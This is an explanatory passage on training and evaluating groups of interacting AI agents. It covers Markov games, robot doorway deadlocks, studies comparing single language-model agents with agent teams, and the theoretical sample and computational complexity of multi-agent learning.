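# Training and testing groups of interacting AI agents, and why it is harder than for a single agent

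## How a group of learning agents differs from a single one

An agent is any system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, and a multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect the same environment. Examples include one company's delivery robots on the same street, two programs playing cards against each other, and several language models splitting a programming job. Engineers have well-developed methods for training and testing a single agent, but these methods work poorly for groups because the result of one agent's action depends on what the other agents do at the same time. An agent that performs well alone can therefore perform badly in a group, and testing it alone may not reveal the problem.

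Agents that work well alone can fail as a group. Suppose a manufacturer tests three delivery robots separately, and each drives through a narrow doorway without touching the frame. To avoid collisions, all three are programmed to stop when another robot is close and heading for the same spot, and to wait until the way is clear. If they arrive at the doorway together, each stops for the other two and none of them gets through, although every robot is following its rule correctly.

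### One agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each moment the environment is in some state $s$; for a robot, that covers its position and speed, the walls and the destination. The agent takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a number, the reward: perhaps +10 for a delivery, −5 for a collision and −0.1 for every second that passes. The agent's policy, written $\pi$ and usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

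$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

Trial and error works here because $P$ and the rewards do not change. If driving straight through the doorway earned a high reward on average over the first five hundred attempts, it will do so over the next five hundred.

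### Several agents

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work and to Michael Littman, who brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994. Each of $N$ agents has its own actions and its own reward. The actions they all take at one moment form the joint action, $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The next state follows $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and agent $i$ receives $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, so both depend on what every agent does. If each agent has five possible actions, three agents have 125 joint actions and ten agents have nearly ten million.

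"Drive forward" therefore no longer has a value of its own. What robot 1 experiences when it drives forward is an average over whatever the other two happen to do:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2, a_3} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, \pi_3(a_3 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2, a_3).$$

To robot 1, the other robots' policies look like part of the physics of the doorway. Robot 1 typically does not know those policies. It can try to learn them, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, or treat the other robots as noise in the environment and apply single-agent methods. The second option is sound while $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ stay fixed. If the other robots are learning too, the left-hand side of the equation changes during training, which researchers call non-stationarity.

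In a group, an agent's best policy also depends on the other agents' policies. The most common substitute for a single best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one Nash equilibrium and may have several.

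Getting through a doorway is harder when there are several agents. In an example with invented payoffs, two robots each make a single choice, to go or wait. The first robot through earns 3 and the second earns 2. If both go or both wait, neither gets through and both earn 0.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 3, B: 2 |
| **A waits** | A: 2, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

"A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But if the robots are identical, see mirror-image scenes and run the same deterministic policy, they always choose the same action and earn 0. Letting each robot choose at random helps only somewhat. In the only equilibrium where both use the same probabilities, each goes with probability 0.6, and one goes while the other waits in 48% of attempts. Each then earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that either would get by reliably going second.

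A full Markov game has one such table for each state, and the joint action determines both the payoffs and which table comes next. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in tight spaces, classes a doorway as a "capacity-one" resource. According to the survey, robots with the same incentives and information can deadlock or keep dodging back and forth unless something breaks the symmetry.

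### What each agent can see

So far every robot has seen the whole state. Real ones have a few sensors and cannot see round the wall. In a partially observable Markov game, agent $i$ receives only its own observation $o_i$ and must act on that, or on its memory of earlier observations. If all the agents also share a single reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) gives the shared reward as the only difference between the two models. The aim in a Dec-POMDP is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total of that reward, when the joint policy has to split into separate pieces:

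$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_N \mid o_1, \dots, o_N) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i).$$

That product is a severe restriction. A controller that saw all three robots could set an order itself, but three separate policies have to produce one together without any of them seeing everything. The restriction applies when the system runs, but not necessarily during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a simulator or central trainer may have the full state even when the agents will not.

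### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Agents have shared interests when they all receive the same reward. For example, if three robots are rewarded only once all their parcels have arrived, none gains by pushing ahead. Two chess programs playing each other have opposed interests, since whatever one wins the other loses. The robots in the payoff table above have mixed interests, because each does better by going first but both prefer either order to a jam.

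With a shared reward, the robots at the doorway would no longer compete over who goes first, but they would still have to settle on an order. If the payoffs in the two successful cells are changed to 5 for each robot, the table still has two equally good answers, and two identical robots still have no way to pick one.

### The doorway in experiments

The jam is well documented in real and simulated robots. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed hand-designed controllers that involve no learning. Each robot works out the velocity that would take it towards its goal, then picks the nearest velocity that keeps a safe distance from the others, even if that means making no progress. Three small wheeled robots running this controller stopped short of their goals and stayed there until someone intervened. Grover and colleagues also proved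 that two robots facing each other on a line, each with its goal beyond the other, must stall. This holds however strongly the designer sets either robot to press forward, even if one is set to press harder than the other.

Robots driven by learned policies can also jam. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) simulated robots that had to swap sides through a doorway 1.5 metres wide. A run succeeded only if every robot arrived within 1,000 steps without a collision. About 16% of runs succeeded with four robots, 48% with six and 39% with eight. In a corridor of the same width and 5 metres long, about 9% succeeded with four robots and none with six or eight. (These figures are approximate because the paper reports 100 runs per setting but gives percentages that 100 runs cannot produce.) Wang and colleagues then added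 a monitor that detects a stall and briefly hands the robots involved to a planner, which works out a passing order. Success rose to between 95% and 100% in every setting with the same driving policy, so the robots could already drive well enough but had lacked a passing order.

These experiments did not test a robot alone, so they do not show how much of the failure was due to the presence of other robots. Chandra and colleagues define a measure that would show this: the time a robot takes to reach its goal in the group, minus the time the same robot takes alone, in the same place and under the same controller.

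*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) describes a similar incident in September 2026, when several robots from the company Coco blocked a sidewalk as they left their station. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them "reroute simultaneously", and said that it had cleared them within minutes. Unlike in the doorway case, one error affected several robots at once, but the blockage still required several robots.

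*FASTFUNNELS* (Rajagopal and Chandra, November 2026) still described navigation that is provably safe, free of deadlock and fast as an open problem for groups of robots. In its method, a single trained policy steers an imaginary ellipse that squeezes through gaps, and each car plans its own path to stay inside the ellipse. The method completed 89% of runs in simulations with one to six cars, but it does not guarantee that the cars will avoid collisions.

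### Trained together, or trained alone and then combined

Robots like these can learn together, so that each robot's policy adapts to the others. Most teams of language models are instead assembled from models that learned their skills separately. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) observes that pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, includes no genuine interaction among several parties. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A developer makes a team by running several of these agents and letting them exchange messages or files. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides and assigns the work, and subagents carry out the parts.

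The Dec-POMDP, a standard model of cooperating agents, fits teams of language models only loosely. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes work that applies the model to such teams by treating an agent's prompt as its observation and its whole response as its action, with one reward shared by all the agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists seven departures from the classical setting. For instance, actions are free text or tool calls, and the orchestrator can create new agents during a task, whereas the standard model fixes the number of agents, $N$, at the start.

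The two kinds of group have different problems. Agents that train together face the shifting learning problem described above, as well as credit assignment, the task of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result. They may also pick up habits that suit only the partners they trained with. A team assembled from finished models avoids these problems while its developer builds it, because none of the models is learning. But its members have never practised together, so any coordination has to come from prompts and message formats. And if every member is a copy of one model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, as the identical robots are.

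Developers have begun to train the members of language-model teams together, which brings back the first set of problems. Zhang considers Kimi K2.5 the clearest public case. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that can start up to 100 subagents. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented parallel agents in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but as of May 2026 they had not disclosed whether they train for coordination. *Large Language Models over Networks* reports that an agent trained against a fixed partner learns to act independently, and that real cooperation appears only when all the members train at once.

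Partial observation also causes problems here. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained teams on a comparator's judgments of which of two attempts was better. This worked when the agents and comparator were both centralised or both decentralised. It mostly failed when a centralised comparator judged decentralised agents, partly because its judgments relied on information the agents lacked.

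### What "emergent" means

People call a jam like the one at the doorway emergent behaviour, a term with three meanings. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) uses it for behaviour that nobody programmed into any single agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it as behaviour that the whole system shows but no part does when viewed individually. It can also mean behaviour that the designers did not expect.

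Something can be emergent in one of these senses without being emergent in the others. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) discusses a light show in which 400 drones form the image of a bird. No single drone looks like a bird, but somebody planned the image and it surprises no one. A lone robot may learn a skill in training that nobody programmed. A broken wheel sensor can surprise everyone, though it is neither an unprogrammed skill nor a group effect. The doorway jam is emergent in the first two senses. It is emergent in the third sense only to some people, since it would surprise a team that had tested its robots only one at a time but not someone who had read Grover and colleagues.

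Only the third sense depends on what the observer knows, since the robots are just as stuck after an engineer learns to foresee the jam. *Ten Questions about Emergence* suggests that a definition probably needs no observer and no element of surprise, but Vega and Nowzari argue that emergence is ultimately subjective and rests on the observer's perception and background knowledge. They are partly right, because somebody must decide which pattern to look for and how many motionless seconds count as a jam. But once an engineer has made those choices about measurement, anyone with the code and the recordings can check the first two senses, which is enough for testing.

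Here, emergent behaviour means a pattern in the group that nobody specified for any member and that appears only when the members interact. It can be harmless, as when robots start taking turns without being programmed to, and it can be predictable. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines an emergent property as one that does not follow solely from the individual policies. The jam at the doorway strictly meets this definition, because it also depends on the width of the door and the robots' arrival times, which the policies do not contain. A simulation that includes those two facts along with the policies can show the jam before any robot leaves the factory.

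### The order of the work

The developer first decides whether the job needs several agents, since one robot making three trips would never meet another in a doorway. If it does, the developer trains the agents, together or separately, or assembles a team from existing models. The developer next tests each robot alone, then all three at the same door. Finally, the developer releases the robots, ideally to a few buildings before many, and someone watches for robots that have stopped moving.

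## Deciding whether to use several agents: gains and training costs

Whether several agents are worth using depends on how much better they do the job than one agent, and on how much training they need to work together. Most of the recent evidence on gains comes from teams of language models, because a developer can assemble a team from already trained models and compare it with a single model on the same tasks. The evidence on training requirements comes largely from theory, where researchers have worked out how much experience a group of learning agents needs and how fast that amount grows with the number of agents.

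### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single language-model agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never exchange messages, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its members message each other. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It covered 260 configurations rather than the full 270 because one model had gone out of service before the last two benchmarks.

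Every configuration had the same prompts and tools and about the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The members of a team therefore had to divide among themselves the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

| Benchmark | One agent's score | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
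| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% on financial analysis means the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but this average is a poor predictor of most individual results.

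Judging from the agents' logs, the results probably differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting a diorite wall in PlanCraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the blocks, and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which is an instant lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages among them used up the budget.

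Teams also tended to lose when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%. They got it by fitting a formula to all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which they convert to about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

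The general idea is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while coordinating the team takes just as much work. The exact figure is less certain, because the 0.040 in the formula is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the 0.236 is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, decentralised teams still gained 5.6%, and on Terminal-Bench centralised teams lost 19.2% although the single agent scored only 34.4%. The figure is a good reason to measure a single agent before building a team, but a score of 40% or 50% is too close to the threshold to be much evidence of whether a team would help.

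Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures are "trace-level" estimates, which the paper derives from the text of the agents' logs and describes as the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. It is also unclear what 17.2 measures for independent teams, since their members never communicate and the paper records no coordination failures for them. The error counts are better evidence that central checking helps. Agents left out a fact they had already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones.

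### Picking the best arrangement without predicting its score

The formula behind the 45% figure has 20 coefficients. It predicts a configuration's score from such things as the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. Kim and colleagues tested it on configurations that they had left out of the fitting. It picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of cases, where random guessing would manage 20%, yet its cross-validated $R^2$ was only 0.373. This measure compares the formula's errors with the errors of someone who always predicts the average score $\bar y$:

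$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y$ is a real score and $\hat y$ the predicted one. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

The two results are compatible because a developer choosing an arrangement only needs the formula to rank the options correctly. Suppose a single agent, a decentralised team and a centralised team score 35, 61 and 63, and a formula predicts 15, 40 and 45. Every prediction is about 20 points too low, and $R^2$ for these three is about −1.4, far worse than predicting the average each time. The formula still correctly ranks the centralised team first. This kind of error arises whenever a formula misjudges how hard a benchmark is. It shifts all five predictions together, so it cancels out when a developer compares them.

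The 87% accuracy applies only within the six benchmarks. For each choice, the formula had been fitted to data that included other configurations from the same benchmark. When the researchers left a benchmark out entirely, the formula predicted its scores poorly, so someone with a new kind of task cannot count on 87% accuracy. The detailed measurements of coordination improved the predicted scores only slightly. A formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an $R^2$ of 0.360.

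### Parallel subagents for coding

Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, but people often give teams of agents a larger one. In OpenAI's Codex, a user can add one sentence to a request, and the main agent may then start subagents that work in parallel on the same files. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) measured the effect of adding that sentence. The agents had to build whole programs and libraries from scratch, and were scored on the share of hidden tests their code passed. The study used two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program and can run the original to compare outputs. In NL2Repo, it has only a written specification.

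| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random tasks, one agent | 76.2% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Same tasks, with subagents | 77.4% | 71.0% | 84.2% |
| Cost with subagents | 3.2 times | 3.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Mean gain, 16 hard tasks | +8.8 points | +6.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Median gain, the 10 hard tasks among the 30 | +2.0 points | +5.6 points | +8.4 points |

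On randomly drawn tasks, the gain from using several agents was small, and about half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain came from a single task. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a gain on any one task is weak evidence of a real improvement. On NL2Repo, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 67.7% to 70.6% at 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better on both benchmarks.

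The gain from subagents looked larger on hard tasks, but across sixteen hard tasks the average gain shrank with each newer model. The pattern was clearest on the database tool atlas. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had passed 47% of the hidden tests when it stopped, and with subagents it reached 77%. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88%, and subagents added 2 points.

These data do not establish that better models generally benefit less from subagents. The newest model does rely less on them on some tasks where they used to help a great deal. But the median gain on the ten tasks in the table's last row, all of which are among the sixteen, rose with each new model. The mean gain fell from 8.8 to 2.8, but a mean is sensitive to a few extreme tasks, and atlas alone could account for nearly a third of that fall. The median over all sixteen tasks rose from 4.9 to 6.7 and then fell to 3.1. Another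 team, Samway and colleagues, built its own groups of agents for ProgramBench and found the largest gains on easy tasks, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge.

### The case for a team and the case for one strong agent

The most obvious advantage of a team is speed. Five minutes into the NL2Repo tasks, agents with subagents had passed 47.2% of the tests and single agents 16.9%. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so each finished module counts immediately. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent in a team wrote that file later than a single agent did (after a median of 11.6 minutes rather than 9.0), so the early lead disappeared. Similarly, three delivery robots save much more time when their parcels go to different streets than when every parcel has to pass through one door.

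A subagent also starts with an empty conversation. After many hours on one job, a model's conversation is full of old plans and test results. Lyu and colleagues saw single agents keep making small changes to the same code with little improvement. After resuming work, one agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests as before.

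But a single agent can have a fresh start too. Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from the code it had written. Over the first hour, it was ahead of an agent with an uninterrupted conversation in all six comparisons, though it finished clearly higher in only one. They also found that much of the extra score on hard tasks came from extra checking, which a single agent can do as well. When they told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, its average score on the hard tasks rose by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 points from adding subagents. The instruction raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. The instruction made little difference with the two newer models, possibly because GPT-6.1 Sol already did about as much checking as the tasks needed.

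A single agent did not reproduce the structure of the team's code as easily. In a long run on the program delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files and scored clearly higher for the same money. But dividing the work can also leave part of it unassigned. When a team built an interpreter for the programming language Lua, each of the nine standard libraries had its own subagent, but two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's internal call stack, and no agent provided it. As a result, the team failed 69 tests that a single agent passed.

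*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, by Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), reports similar results on speed and fragility. Agents repeatedly edited the script that trains a small language model, ran it for five or ten minutes and kept any change that helped. A single agent improved the script at first and then stalled, while three subagents working separately improved it faster early on. Part of the subagents' early lead may come from extra attempts, because their system could run up to four training jobs per round and the single agent ran one. A third arrangement, in which three specialists took turns editing one script, was more fragile. Shen and colleagues attribute this to several agents writing the same code.

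Most claims about teams are hard to judge because teams also spend more. Anthropic has reported, as Lyu and colleagues note, that token use explains 80% of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance. A fair test therefore gives the single agent the same budget as the team. If the single agent then does as well, the team's remaining advantage is speed, which may still be worth paying for. The models in Kim's study are now several generations old, so a developer should repeat the comparison with current ones.

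### Ten agents, ten million combinations

A team of already trained models costs money each time it runs. Agents that learn together by trial and error also need training, and the experience they require can grow very quickly as agents are added.

Suppose ten robots share a warehouse and each can move in four directions or wait. They have $5 \times 10 = 50$ individual actions but $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, where a joint action is one choice of action for every robot. An eleventh robot would add five individual actions and about 39 million joint actions.

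The most direct way to learn a Markov game runs straight into the larger number. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call it the plug-in method. The learner has a simulator that it can start in any state with any joint action. It tries every combination many times, counts how often each next state follows, and then computes an equilibrium of the game it has estimated. If the game has $S$ states and lasts $H$ steps, and agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, the number of samples it needs is roughly

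$$\frac{S H^4 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its own policy, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the training required, as it does for a single agent. The product $\prod_i A_i$ comes from having a group, because the method builds a complete model of the warehouse, including what would happen if all ten robots drove into the same corner, even if they never would. Researchers call the growth of this product with the number of agents the curse of multi-agency.

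### Learning from each agent's own viewpoint

A robot can choose well among its five actions without the complete model. It only needs to know how well each action works on average, given what the other nine robots are doing. It can estimate these five averages in each state by trying the actions while the others act, without listing the combinations of the other robots' actions.

The difficulty is that the averages shift as the other robots learn. This non-stationarity also makes training unstable. The newer algorithms address it with methods from the theory of repeated play against an opponent who may do anything. In one such method, Follow-the-Regularised-Leader (FTRL), an agent gives more probability to actions that have done well so far, while a penalty term keeps it from jumping to whichever action is currently ahead.

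Such methods keep an agent's regret low. In a game with a single move that agents repeat for $K$ rounds, agent $i$'s regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing its best fixed action every time:

$$R_i = \max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ r_i(a, a_{-i}^k) - r_i(a_i^k, a_{-i}^k) \Big],$$

where $a_i^k$ is its own action in round $k$ and $a_{-i}^k$ the actions of all the others. Now suppose $R_i / K$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every agent. Draw one of the $K$ past rounds at random, and have every agent repeat what it did in that round. An agent that ignored the draw and always played $a$ instead would gain at most $R_i/K$ on average, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. So nobody has much reason to opt out, although no agent ever looked at a joint action from anyone's viewpoint but its own.

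The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents may follow a shared random signal instead of making their random choices separately, as they do in a Nash equilibrium. The only requirement is that no agent would do better by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.

In the full game, which has many states and steps, the learners apply this idea in every state. V-learning stores the value of each state for each agent and has no table of joint actions. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) extended it to many players in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. Chen and colleagues describe Q-FTRL, which uses a simulator and collects separate samples for each agent.

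| Method | Cost grows with | Ten agents with five actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | product of the action counts | 9,765,625 |
| Q-FTRL | sum of the action counts | 50 |
| V-learning | largest action count | 5 |

The last column shows only the factor in the number of samples that depends on the agents' action counts. For V-learning, this factor is just the largest action count, because all the agents learn from the same episodes. But the number of samples V-learning needs grows faster with the length of the game than Q-FTRL's does. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a factor smaller than the largest action count. They conjecture that some algorithm can reach this limit without needing as many extra samples for long games as V-learning does.

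### What the weaker equilibrium gives up

A shared signal can help agents coordinate. In the doorway example, where the first robot through earns 3 and the second earns 2, the robots could flip one coin and let A go first on heads and B on tails. Each would then earn 2.5 on average, compared with 1.2 when each chooses at random independently. If one robot ignored the coin while the other followed it, it would average 1.5 by always going or 1 by always waiting, so both do better to follow the coin.

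But a coarse correlated equilibrium can also be bad. Suppose the signal sends both robots forward in 40% of attempts, causing a jam, and sends A alone in 30% and B alone in 30%. Each robot earns 1.5 on average. A robot that always went would earn 0.9, because its partner waits only 30% of the time, and one that always waited would earn 1.4. Neither robot can gain by ignoring the signal, so this is also an equilibrium, and an algorithm that guarantees only an equilibrium could stop there.

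The robots also need the shared signal while they are working. The method of Song and colleagues outputs a policy in which all the players use the same random draws to decide which earlier stage of training to copy. Robots can do this by storing the same list of random numbers before they set out. It is harder for agents with different owners, or for agents that lose their place in the list.

When all the agents receive the same reward, a Nash equilibrium can again be learned in a practical number of episodes. Song and colleagues train one agent at a time while the others keep their policies fixed, so each round is an ordinary single-agent problem. They then keep the change that improves the result most. Every accepted change raises the shared reward, which has a maximum, so the process must stop. The number of episodes grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, multiplied by a factor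 that grows at most in proportion to the number of agents. The same argument covers the wider class of potential games, in which one common quantity rises whenever an agent improves its own result.

A group can stop improving before it finds the best solution. Suppose two robots earn 5 if both use the left aisle, 1 if both use the right aisle and nothing otherwise. Both using the right aisle is a Nash equilibrium because either robot would lose by switching alone, so a method that changes one robot at a time cannot move them to the left aisle.

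### What remains hard

Song and colleagues cite proofs that, in games without special structure, the number of samples any algorithm needs to learn a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. This holds even for an approximate equilibrium of a game with a single move, two actions per player and no noise in the payoffs. Shortening the robots' game or simplifying their choices would therefore not remove the problem, and neither would a better learning algorithm.

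Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, show that it is also harder to predict how much data a group will need. For one agent, earlier work had found a single measure of a problem's difficulty that gives good upper and lower limits on the required data. The corresponding measure for several agents leaves a wider gap between the limits, and they prove that no reasonable measure can close it. They trace this to their finding that learning an equilibrium is as hard as a single-agent problem in which the agent never sees its reward. Roughly, whether a group is at an equilibrium depends on what each agent would have earned by acting differently, which no single observation reveals.

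Even when the agents know the game perfectly and need no samples, computing a Nash equilibrium can take too long. The problem belongs to a class called PPAD. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes these as problems that provably have a solution but no known efficient way to find it. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as difficult as computing an approximate Nash equilibrium, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Most researchers think no efficient method exists for PPAD-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

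Games between two players with exactly opposed interests are an exception, since fast methods for them have existed for decades. But *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that computing approximate Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete even when two players face two others and each pair shares one reward. Settling for a weaker equilibrium usually helps. In a correlated equilibrium, which lies between Nash and coarse correlated, no agent gains by disobeying its instruction even after seeing it. In an ordinary game, such an equilibrium is the solution of a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) shows that computing one is also PPAD-complete in polytope games, where a player picks a point from a region with flat sides instead of an action from a short list.

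The harshest result applies to agents that share a reward and each see only part of their environment, a setting called a Dec-POMDP. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that some problems in NEXP have no efficient algorithm, so a NEXP-complete problem has none either.

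Counting the possible policies gives some idea of why. Suppose each robot has two actions and sees one of two things after every step, such as "clear" or "blocked". Over five steps, there are $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ possible histories of what it has seen so far, including the empty history at the start. A policy assigns an action to each history, so each robot has $2^{31}$, or about two billion, possible policies. Two robots have about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies.

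A lone robot with poor sight has just as many policies, but it can simplify the problem by compressing everything it has seen into probabilities for where things are and planning from those. These probabilities are not enough for two robots, because robot 1's best action depends on what robot 2 is about to do. That depends on what robot 2 has seen, which robot 1 does not know.

### From worst cases to real systems

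These worst-case results rule out a method that quickly and reliably solves every game of a given type, but they do not show that the problem in any particular warehouse is hard. Real groups often have structure that the worst cases lack. For example, robots mostly affect the few others nearby, and a company can give its own robots a shared reward. The theorems also describe how computing time grows with the size of the game, so they may matter little for three robots. Several of the PPAD results, including the one for two against two, concern approximations that must become more precise as the game grows, so they do not directly apply to a developer who would accept a fixed 5% shortfall.

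Practice supports this to some extent. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have played StarCraft and Dota 2, games with team play and too many possibilities for any of these methods to list. Nobody has proved that the resulting policies are close to an equilibrium. Their developers accepted the lack of a guarantee and tested the policies by having them play the games.

The encouraging theorems need the same caution. Every sample count above is multiplied by $S$, the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as the number of joint actions does. Ten robots on a floor of 100 squares have up to $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations of positions. Q-FTRL cuts the factor for actions from nearly ten million to 50 but doesn't reduce the factor for states. In practice developers use neural networks, which can treat similar states alike, but these bounds assume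 a separate table entry for each state. The bounds fit language models even less well, because their actions are free text.

Developers can thus use theory to identify which requests are likely to need a lot of computation, such as finding an exact Nash equilibrium among many agents with conflicting aims, but not to calculate how much training a particular group will need. They can estimate that roughly by training two robots, then three, then four, and seeing how quickly the number of episodes rises before they commit to ten.

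## Keeping learning stable while the other agents also learn

When several agents learn at the same time, each one's progress makes the others' past experience out of date. The agents may then cycle through the same strategies or lose skills they had already learned. Developers can stabilise training in several ways, but each has a drawback, such as needing more computing power, requiring central access to every agent's data, or leaving agents less free to specialise.

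### How experience goes out of date

In the doorway example, the first robot through earns 3, the second earns 2, and a jam earns both of them 0. If each robot starts by going in half of its attempts, robot A earns an average of 1.5 when it goes and 1 when it waits, so it learns to go more often, and so does robot B. Once both go 90% of the time, going earns an average of only 0.3 and waiting earns 1.8. A's estimate of the value of going, based on its first five hundred attempts, is still 1.5, even though every reward was recorded correctly. If both robots then react strongly and start waiting 90% of the time, going earns an average of 2.7, and the same estimate is too low.

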